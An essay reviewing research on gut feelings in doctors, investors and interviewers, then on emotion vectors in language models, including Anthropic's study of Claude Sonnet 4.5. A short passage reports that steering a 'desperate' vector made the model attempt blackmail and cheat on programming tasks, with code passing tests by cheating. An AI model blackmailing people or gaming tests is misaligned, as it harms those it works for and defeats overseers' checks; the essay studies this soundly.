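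The feeling may still have carried information. Doctors were far more likely to have a gut feeling when a child had a crackling sound in the chest, and adjusting statistically for such signs removes whatever the feeling has in common with them. The result suggests that the feeling added little to what a careful examination had already found. Treatment could also have hidden some of the feeling's value, if antibiotics or an early referral kept the children that doctors worried about from getting worse.

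*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of feverish children in a hospital emergency department, also found that a gut feeling of serious illness had limited value, especially when it came from junior doctors. Parents' concern was of little use there either, perhaps because nearly all parents who take a child to hospital are worried. Doctors' sense of reassurance was more useful because it predicted that a child had no serious bacterial infection.

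### Cancer and other illness in adults

*Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) combined four studies in which GPs had recorded whether they had a gut feeling about cancer. The likelihood ratios in the last column are calculated from the counts.

| Patients | Cancer when GP had a gut feeling | Cancer when GP did not | Odds ratio | Likelihood ratio |
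|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, general practice | 8 of 256 (3.1%) | 22 of 4,262 (0.5%) | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Six European countries, abdominal symptoms | 64 of 1,097 (5.8%) | 65 of 5,167 (1.3%) | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Norway, general practice | 58 of 1,515 (3.8%) | 24 of 3,854 (0.6%) | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Denmark, patients already on a cancer pathway | 69 of 287 (24.0%) | 138 of 982 (14.1%) | 1.9 | 1.6 |

On average, the odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times as high when a doctor had a gut feeling (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94). Without the last study, the figure is 5.43 and the other three studies agree closely. The last study probably differs because a GP had been worried enough to refer every patient in it, so a gut feeling distinguished less between them.

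These hunches were much less informative than those about children in Flanders, with likelihood ratios between 1.6 and 4.8. An odds ratio of 6 means that the odds of cancer were six times as high in patients who prompted a gut feeling as in those who did not, but cancer can still be uncommon in both groups. In the three studies of patients not yet on a cancer pathway, at least 94% of those who prompted a gut feeling in a GP were not diagnosed with cancer during the study.

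Doctors are also more likely to find cancer in patients they investigate. In the Norwegian study, GPs investigated 89.5% of patients when they had a gut feeling about cancer and 30.6% when they did not. Some of the uninvestigated patients may have had cancers that nobody found before the study ended, which would make the gut feelings look more accurate than they were.

For *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022) asked 155 Spanish GPs to fill in questionnaires about their consultations with a total of 1,487 patients who had a new complaint. The GPs had a sense of alarm in 22% of consultations and a sense of reassurance in 75%. Within two months, 4.6% of the patients had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease. The sense of alarm had a sensitivity of 59%, a specificity of 79% and a likelihood ratio of 2.8.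 When a GP felt it, the chance of such a diagnosis rose from 4.6% to 12%. It still predicted serious disease after the researchers allowed for age and for symptoms associated with cancer, so it apparently added information that a checklist of those factors would miss.

In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025) studied 444 adults with signs of infection at a hospital in Basel. After a brief first contact with each patient, and before any blood tests or scans, a senior doctor marked the probability of a bacterial infection on a line from 0 to 10. The median score was 8.2 for patients with a bacterial infection and 2.3 for patients with a viral one.

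A common summary of such scores is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than one without it; guessing gives .50. The doctors' figure was .87 after adjustment for age and sex. The best blood marker, C-reactive protein, reached .76. The doctors had the advantage of combining the patient's history, appearance and vital signs, whereas the researchers considered each marker separately.

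The same doctors were much worse at predicting death, and were far too pessimistic. They thought 82 patients had more than a 50% chance of dying within 30 days, but only 16 of them died. The hunch still had some value, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5.

Health services already use gut feelings when deciding whom to test. For *GPs' use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk*, Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 19 GPs in Oxfordshire who had referred patients to a cancer pathway that lists gut feeling as a criterion. An evaluation of the county's pathway for vague symptoms covered more than 4,800 patients (University of Oxford, 2025), and doctors found cancer or another serious condition in almost one in five (Newton, 2025). That figure includes patients with symptoms such as weight loss, so it doesn't show how accurate the hunches alone were. *Diagnosing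 Sepsis in Primary Care*, a May 2026 review, cites surveys in which up to 98% of GPs named intuition as their main way of assessing possible sepsis, but these surveys don't show how often the GPs were right.

### Investors who expect to lose

Angel investors put their own money into very young companies, which may have no sales or profits to analyse. Huang and Pearce (2015), in *Managing the Unknowable*, studied how these investors decide, using fieldwork, an experiment and a test that followed investments over time. The investors expected to lose their money on most investments and were looking for a few extraordinary successes. They used both analysis and intuition, but tended to follow their intuition when the two conflicted. Their assessments of the entrepreneur predicted which companies would be extraordinarily profitable four years later.

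Laura Huang also interviewed or observed more than 100 angel investors over about a decade. *Is 'Gut Feel' a Good Reason to Invest in a Startup?* (2018) reports that decisions they attributed to gut feel led to fewer successes, but the successful companies performed much better.

Whether such a record is good depends on how we score it. Suppose two investors each put $10,000 into each of ten companies. The first chooses by the numbers, and four of the companies return three times the money, or $120,000 in total. The second chooses by gut feel, and one company returns 30 times the money, or $300,000. All the other investments become worthless. The first investor picks four times as many winners but makes a profit of $20,000, compared with $200,000 for the second.

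The second record also depends far more on luck, because the investor would have lost everything if that one company had failed. Distinguishing accurate gut feelings from luck would take a great many investments, and few people make enough. Angel investors also often advise the companies they fund and introduce them to customers, so an investor who feels strongly about an entrepreneur may help the company succeed.

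*The Role of Investor Gut Feel in Managing Complexity and Extreme Risk* (Huang, 2018) uses "gut feel" in an unusual sense, to mean a set of "emotion-cognitions" that draw on expertise, and rejects the idea that it is a rapid, nonconscious impulse. An investor may study a company's accounts for weeks and then report a gut feel informed by them. Even if this judgement predicts success, the feeling in it may not. Huang's study recorded investors' hunches without measuring feeling separately. The study of London traders and their heartbeats included a bodily measure but didn't record the traders' hunches.

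### Interviews that make predictions worse

An impression of a person can also harm judgement. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, had students predict other students' grade averages from useful background information, such as earlier grades. For some of the students, the predictors also held an unstructured interview, in which they could ask whatever they liked, and this made their predictions less accurate.

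In some interviews, the interviewee secretly used a random system to choose answers. The interviewers formed impressions as confidently as they did after real answers. In another study, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

Dana and colleagues explain this with two tendencies. People can make sense of almost anything an interviewee says, so even random answers seem to reveal what the person is like. And once people have formed an impression, they give less weight to the grades, which are better information.

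A simple case shows how much dilution can reduce accuracy. Suppose earlier grades correlate .60 with later ones, and the impression from an interview is unrelated to either but varies as much as the earlier grades. An interviewer who gives earlier grades and the impression equal weight will feel better informed, but the impression adds nothing but noise, and the predictions will correlate with later grades at only .60/√2, or about .42.

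The participants were students without training in interviewing, and the researchers didn't measure the participants' feelings about the people they interviewed. The study therefore shows that confident impressions can be worthless, but not that affect produced them. An interviewer might have expected good grades from someone because they liked them, or might have reasoned that a student who gets up early must work hard.

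### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein propose two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Intuition can be skilled even when outcomes are uncertain. A poker player, for example, can learn which bets are favourable even though many good bets lose.

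The conditions explain the interview result well. Earlier grades are a valid cue to later ones, but a casual conversation apparently isn't, and the students hadn't practised learning from it. Professionals may not do much better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found poor performance among experienced personnel selectors and college admissions officers.

They also fit the doctors in Basel. A patient with a bacterial infection often looks and behaves differently from one with a virus, and laboratory results soon show whether the doctor was right. Deaths within 30 days are rarer and may happen after the patient has left the emergency doctor's care, so the doctor has fewer chances to learn to predict them. Kahneman and Klein call such mixtures of skill and lack of skill in one profession "fractionated expertise", and think they are the rule.

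GPs are a less clear case. Valid cues to serious infection exist, but only about one child in 185 in the Flemish study had such an infection, and a GP may never hear what happened to a child who went elsewhere. But GPs see healthy and mildly ill children every day. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that gut feelings depend mainly on knowing what is normal, and a doctor can learn that without seeing many rare diseases.

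If hunches come from learning, experienced doctors should have better ones. The evidence is inconsistent:

- In Flanders, each extra year since graduation made a doctor about 5% less likely to report a gut feeling separate from the clinical assessment, and experienced doctors' hunches were no more accurate.
- In England, clinicians with more years in practice reported more gut feelings.
- In a Dutch study that Friedemann Smith and colleagues describe, 43% of patients whom GPs with over 15 years' experience referred on a gut feeling turned out to have cancer, compared with 26% for less experienced GPs.

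Van den Bruel and colleagues explain their result by suggesting that doctors gradually learn to notice consciously what once gave them only a vague unease. If so, the remaining gut feelings concern the hardest cases, and we can't judge a doctor's skill by them alone. Learning may not explain the Dutch result, since older GPs may have older patients, who get cancer more often.

Angel investors are the hardest case for Kahneman and Klein to explain, because investments take years to succeed or fail and each investor sees few outcomes. Kahneman and Klein are most sceptical about predicting share prices, which already reflect public information. They allow that an analyst may be able to judge whether a firm will do well commercially, so there could be valid cues to a new company's success. But because feedback is so slow, they would expect investors to develop little skill, whereas Huang and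 Pearce found that investors could pick out extraordinary successes. Perhaps the investors had learned to judge people elsewhere, for instance by running companies themselves.

Such explanations are easy to find once the result is known. To test the two conditions properly, researchers would have to rate the cues and the feedback in advance, for example by checking how well a statistical formula predicts the outcome, and then see where experts do well.

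Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. His feedback was prompt and clear, and it confirmed his predictions every time. A GP's referrals and an investor's advice can also affect the outcomes used to check their judgements, though less severely.

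Where cues are weak, a formula often beats an expert because it applies them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 comparisons, in which formulas did better in 63, experts in eight, and neither in 65. But a formula can include a hunch. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for children based on a doctor's gut feeling, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in children aged 1 to 2½. Treating any one of the four as a warning gives a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%. Gut feeling alone missed more than a third of the serious infections in the Flemish study, so the rule is much better for ruling out serious infection, but it gives many more false alarms.

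### Affect, or recognition under another name

These studies give some of the best evidence that hunches can be accurate, but little evidence on whether the hunches are affective. A doctor who reports a "gut feeling" might be uneasy or simply think that something doesn't fit. According to the recognition account, the doctor matches the child's appearance to a pattern stored in memory, and any unease comes afterwards.

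Some of the evidence supports affect as the basis of gut feelings. In the interviews that Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed, GPs described a "lurch of your stomach" or hairs rising on the back of the neck. GPs who considered themselves empathetic were also more likely to report using gut feelings. But people can have a bodily reaction to something after they have recognised it as dangerous, and GPs also described their gut feelings as the sum of their knowledge and experience.

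The Spanish results suggest the opposite. GPs who enjoyed analytical thinking had a sense of alarm more often, while GPs' faith in their own intuition made no clear difference. The questionnaire also detected a gut feeling in 97% of consultations, so it may be recording any overall judgement about a patient, whether or not the doctor felt anything.

In Spain, GPs had a sense of alarm in 30% of consultations that were not in their native language, compared with 20% of the others. A theory based on affect or processing fluency could explain this difference, since a difficult conversation may feel slightly wrong and the GP may attribute that feeling to the patient. But recognition can explain it too, because a GP who understands less has less reason to be reassured.

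Parents' worry raises the same question. A doctor might catch a parent's anxiety and mistake it for a sense that the child is ill, or might calmly treat the worry as evidence from someone who knows the child well. Either would produce the correlation in Flanders, and either would make the doctor's hunch more accurate if the parent is right.

An experiment could separate the two. The simplest design would show half of the doctors a distressing film before they judge the child, but that would test only incidental affect. It would also need many doctors, because the effects of incidental mood have been small in large studies.

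Researchers could change the integral feeling more directly by having actors play the parents, saying the same words in either a calm or a frightened voice. Doctors would rate their own pleasure, arousal and dominance before judging the child. A frightened voice would still be information about the child as well as a source of unease, so it would help to tell some doctors that this parent always sounds frightened. Doctors who rely on the voice as evidence should then ignore it, but those who have caught the parent's fear may still feel that something is wrong.

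## Valence and arousal in language models

Researchers can study language models more directly than they can study doctors, because they can alter a model's internal activity without changing the text it processes.

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. As it processes each piece, its successive layers produce long lists of numbers, which are its internal activity. Researchers can describe a pattern in these numbers as a direction, or vector. An emotion vector is a direction that corresponds to an emotion concept, such as fear. The name doesn't imply that the program feels anything.

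### Emotion vectors from stories

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported such vectors in one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words. For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. Every story followed a character who felt the emotion, but the model was not allowed to name it, so a story about fear might mention numb fingers and shallow breathing.

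The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They left out the opening of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet.

vector for "afraid" = average activity on "afraid" stories − average activity across all 171 emotions

The subtraction removed whatever the stories had in common. The researchers also removed the main directions in which activity varied on emotionless dialogues, since these directions probably have little to do with emotion.

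One check varied only the dose in a message from a user who reports feeling great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, although the user sounded just as cheerful. So the vectors respond to what a text means and not only to its emotional words.

The researchers used principal component analysis, a method similar to factor analysis, to find the main differences among the 171 vectors. The first component accounted for about a quarter of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for about 15% and ran from serene and reflective states to angry and playful ones. For the 45 words that also had human ratings, the first component correlated .81 with pleasure and the second .66 with arousal.

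In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) traces those ratings to Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 study, which also supplied the coordinates for fear and anger. Russell and Mehrabian also collected dominance ratings, but Sofroniew and colleagues compared their components only with pleasure and arousal.

The omission matters because the second component may not be pure arousal. "Angry" and "playful" were at its most activated end, whereas the 1977 raters thought "terrified" more aroused than "angry". Perhaps the component mixes arousal with a sense of control. The model's activity distinguishes fear from anger, since the two fell into separate groups when the researchers clustered the vectors, but we don't know whether dominance separates them. Hollowell mentions a 2025 study by Reichman and colleagues in which the leading components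 resembled valence and dominance. Correlating the vectors with the 1977 dominance ratings would be an easy next step.

### Choosing between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the vectors affect choices. They listed 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, a rating from chess that rises when an option beats strong competitors. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

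They also measured how active each vector was while the model processed each activity. Activity along the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at .71, and activity along the "hostile" vector at −.74. Both correlations are strong but leave about half of the variance unexplained. For example, admitting to being uncertain or wrong had the highest Elo score but barely activated "blissful". Working on something boring activated it much more but scored only 1,159.

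A correlation like this could arise even if the vectors didn't affect the model's choices. Anthropic trains its models to refuse to help with fraud, and a description of fraud is likely to activate "hostile" regardless. The researchers therefore strengthened a vector while the model processed half of the activities. Strengthening "blissful" raised those activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an option that had won half its contests would win about 77% with "blissful" strengthened and about 15% with "hostile" strengthened.

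Across the 35 vectors tested, the size of the shift correlated .85 with the vector's original correlation with the Elo scores. The pattern was similar in the model before it was trained as an assistant, so assistant training can't be the whole explanation.

Valence seems to account for much of this. Claude rated the valence and arousal of all 171 words, and its ratings agreed closely with human ratings for the 45 words that people had also rated. Vectors for more pleasant emotions tended to have higher correlations with the Elo scores (r = .76), while those for more arousing emotions tended to have lower ones.

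This is a stronger causal test than most experiments on people allow, because the researchers changed the internal state directly and tied it to particular options, so it resembled integral affect. But the intervention also affected how the model processed information about the options, a drawback similar to that of scent in shops. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people while they strengthened "blissful". At a moderate strength, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At the strength used in the choice experiment, it stopped mentioning fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. Part of the 212-point shift may therefore come from the model no longer registering what the activity was.

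The change was also large. The researchers added the "blissful" vector at a strength of .5, while its normal values across the activities ranged only from about −.02 to .04. If these figures are on the same scale, the added strength was more than ten times the highest normal value. The experiment shows that these vectors can sway choices, but it is weaker evidence about how much they do so in ordinary use.

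In tests, strengthening the "desperate" vector also made the model more likely to attempt blackmail and to cheat on programming tasks, while strengthening "calm" made both less likely. Valence can't explain all of this, because strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Adding arousal doesn't fully explain the results either. Strengthening "calm" and weakening "nervous" should both make the model's state more pleasant and less activated, yet weakening "nervous" increased blackmail. With "nervous" weakened, the model wrote confidently and expressed few moral doubts, so something like control or certainty may matter here, as it seems to for anger and fear in people.

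### Open models: clear valence, unstable arousal

Several groups have looked for the same dimensions in open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. Hollowell followed Anthropic's procedure as closely as possible with Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had not been trained as an assistant. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues used two smaller models and Saif Mohammad's word ratings in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026).

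In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used 27 emotion categories to derive a valence direction and an arousal direction in models from the Llama and Qwen families. They then checked whether the directions matched human ratings of 44,728 words.

| Study | Model | Correlation with human valence | Correlation with human arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .81 | .66 |
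| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | .72 | .67 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | .76 at best | .45 at best |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | .83 at best | .41 at best |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama and Qwen families | .71 at best | .23 at best |

The "at best" figures come from whichever layer gave the highest correlation, so they somewhat overstate the models' performance. For the first two rows, the researchers chose a layer by its depth.

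Hollowell's two correlations are about equal, but he doesn't count arousal as replicated. When he recalculated the components from the 45 rated words alone, arousal no longer matched the second component. Its correlation with that component also changed sign repeatedly in the earlier layers and settled only after layer 26 of 46, while valence was much steadier.

In van der Ben and colleagues' study, both models showed arousal more clearly in stories written by Gemma than in those written by Apertus, where the correlation never exceeded .21. The researchers suggest that Gemma's stories contain more varied signs of bodily arousal. They also had only nine stories per emotion from each model, compared with Anthropic's 1,200, and a weak signal is harder to detect in a small sample.

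Images give a similar result. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived vectors for six emotions from stories, photographs of faces and artificial pictures. Agreement with human valence was fairly stable across these sources, but agreement with arousal varied. With only six emotions, though, a single misplaced one can change a correlation a lot.

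Arousal may be harder to find because it depends more on context. Sun and colleagues point out that a single word conveys a good deal about valence but little about how agitated a situation is. Hollowell's results support this. Before the model combines words, it assigns each one a fixed list of numbers. Vectors built from those lists alone correlated .48 with human ratings of valence, but only .18 with ratings of arousal. Noise in the human ratings is a less likely explanation, since raters agreed well about arousal in the 2018 version of Mohammad's word list.

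The models can have an arousal dimension even if the correlation is low. When Sun and colleagues strengthened their arousal direction, the models wrote text that was more agitated but hardly more positive or negative.

The emotions sometimes form a V rather than Russell's circle. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found this shape in two open models, with neutral at the point and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Human ratings often form a V too, because people tend to find both very good and very bad things arousing. The models' layout matched human valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of one model and 17 of 32 layers of the other.

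### Why the geometry is unsurprising

Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the geometry particularly surprising. A model that learns to predict human writing has to predict what frightened and delighted people say, and writers use similar words for similar emotions. The researchers expected that a much simpler program might recover a similar structure from the stories, or even from the emotion words alone.

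*World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives some support to this. Averaging fixed word vectors was enough to identify the emotion a text expressed, even on new topics and when the text avoided naming the emotion. For example, words such as "arrested" and "jobless" can indicate that a man in a story is desperate without the word "desperate" appearing. The match with human ratings therefore reflects human language more than anything particular to Claude. The experiments that strengthened vectors are more informative because they examined effects on the model's choices, which fixed word vectors alone can't produce.

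Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that their results don't show that the model has any subjective experience. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour modelled on those of emotional people. The vectors differ from human affect in other ways too:

- The model has no heartbeat or sweat glands for the vectors to reflect.
- The same vectors apply to the user, to fictional characters and to the assistant.
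- Their activity follows whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person's mood usually lasts.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that human emotions reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's vectors change its output without doing this. If affect is felt goodness or badness, these studies have found representations of affect but leave open whether the model has affect itself.

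### Emotions as a value function

A model could still use such representations for the job that affect does in people. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview Patel published in November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that emotions correspond to "some kind of a value function thing" in machine learning. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions, rather like Damasio's patients.

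A value function estimates how well things will turn out before the outcome is known. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something and then learns from a score. If the score comes only at the end, the program may take thousands of steps before it learns anything. A value function lets it learn along the way:

value = expected final score from this point on

signal = value after a step − value before it

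Suppose a chess player carelessly loses a piece, and their chance of winning falls from 60% to 20%. The signal is the change, .20 − .60 = −.40, so the player can learn at once that the move was bad. On this view, the unease someone feels when viewing a flat is a low estimate of how living there would turn out.

Sutskever compared emotions to value functions only tentatively. He said machine learning had no great analogy for emotions, because value functions didn't play a prominent role in current practice. He also suggested that emotions might modulate a person's value function, which is a weaker claim than that they are one. He thought emotions work in so many situations because they are simple, but that they can also mislead, as hunger perhaps does where food is plentiful.

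The results from Claude fit the comparison in two respects. Vectors with positive valence were associated with the options the model chose, and strengthening them made it choose those options more often, as expected of a value estimate. In one programming task, the "desperate" vector also became more active as the model's attempts failed and less active once its code passed the tests. The code passed by cheating, so if the vector tracked value, it tracked the test score rather than the quality of the work.

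However, a value function has to predict outcomes, and Sofroniew and colleagues compared the vectors with the model's choices, not with how well things later turned out. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer, reporting units whose activity predicts the expected value of the model's current state and others that track errors in that prediction. The comparison between valence and a value function would have much better support if the activity of those units rose and fell with the valence of the emotion vectors, and if weakening one changed the other.

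Even then it would cover only valence. A value function gives a single number, which isn't enough to explain why fear and anger, which are about equally unpleasant, sometimes push people's judgements in opposite directions. Researchers also still dispute what the brain-damaged patients show about emotion. For now, the comparison is a reasonable hypothesis about what valence does. There is some causal evidence for it from one model's choices, but little evidence that the estimates are accurate.
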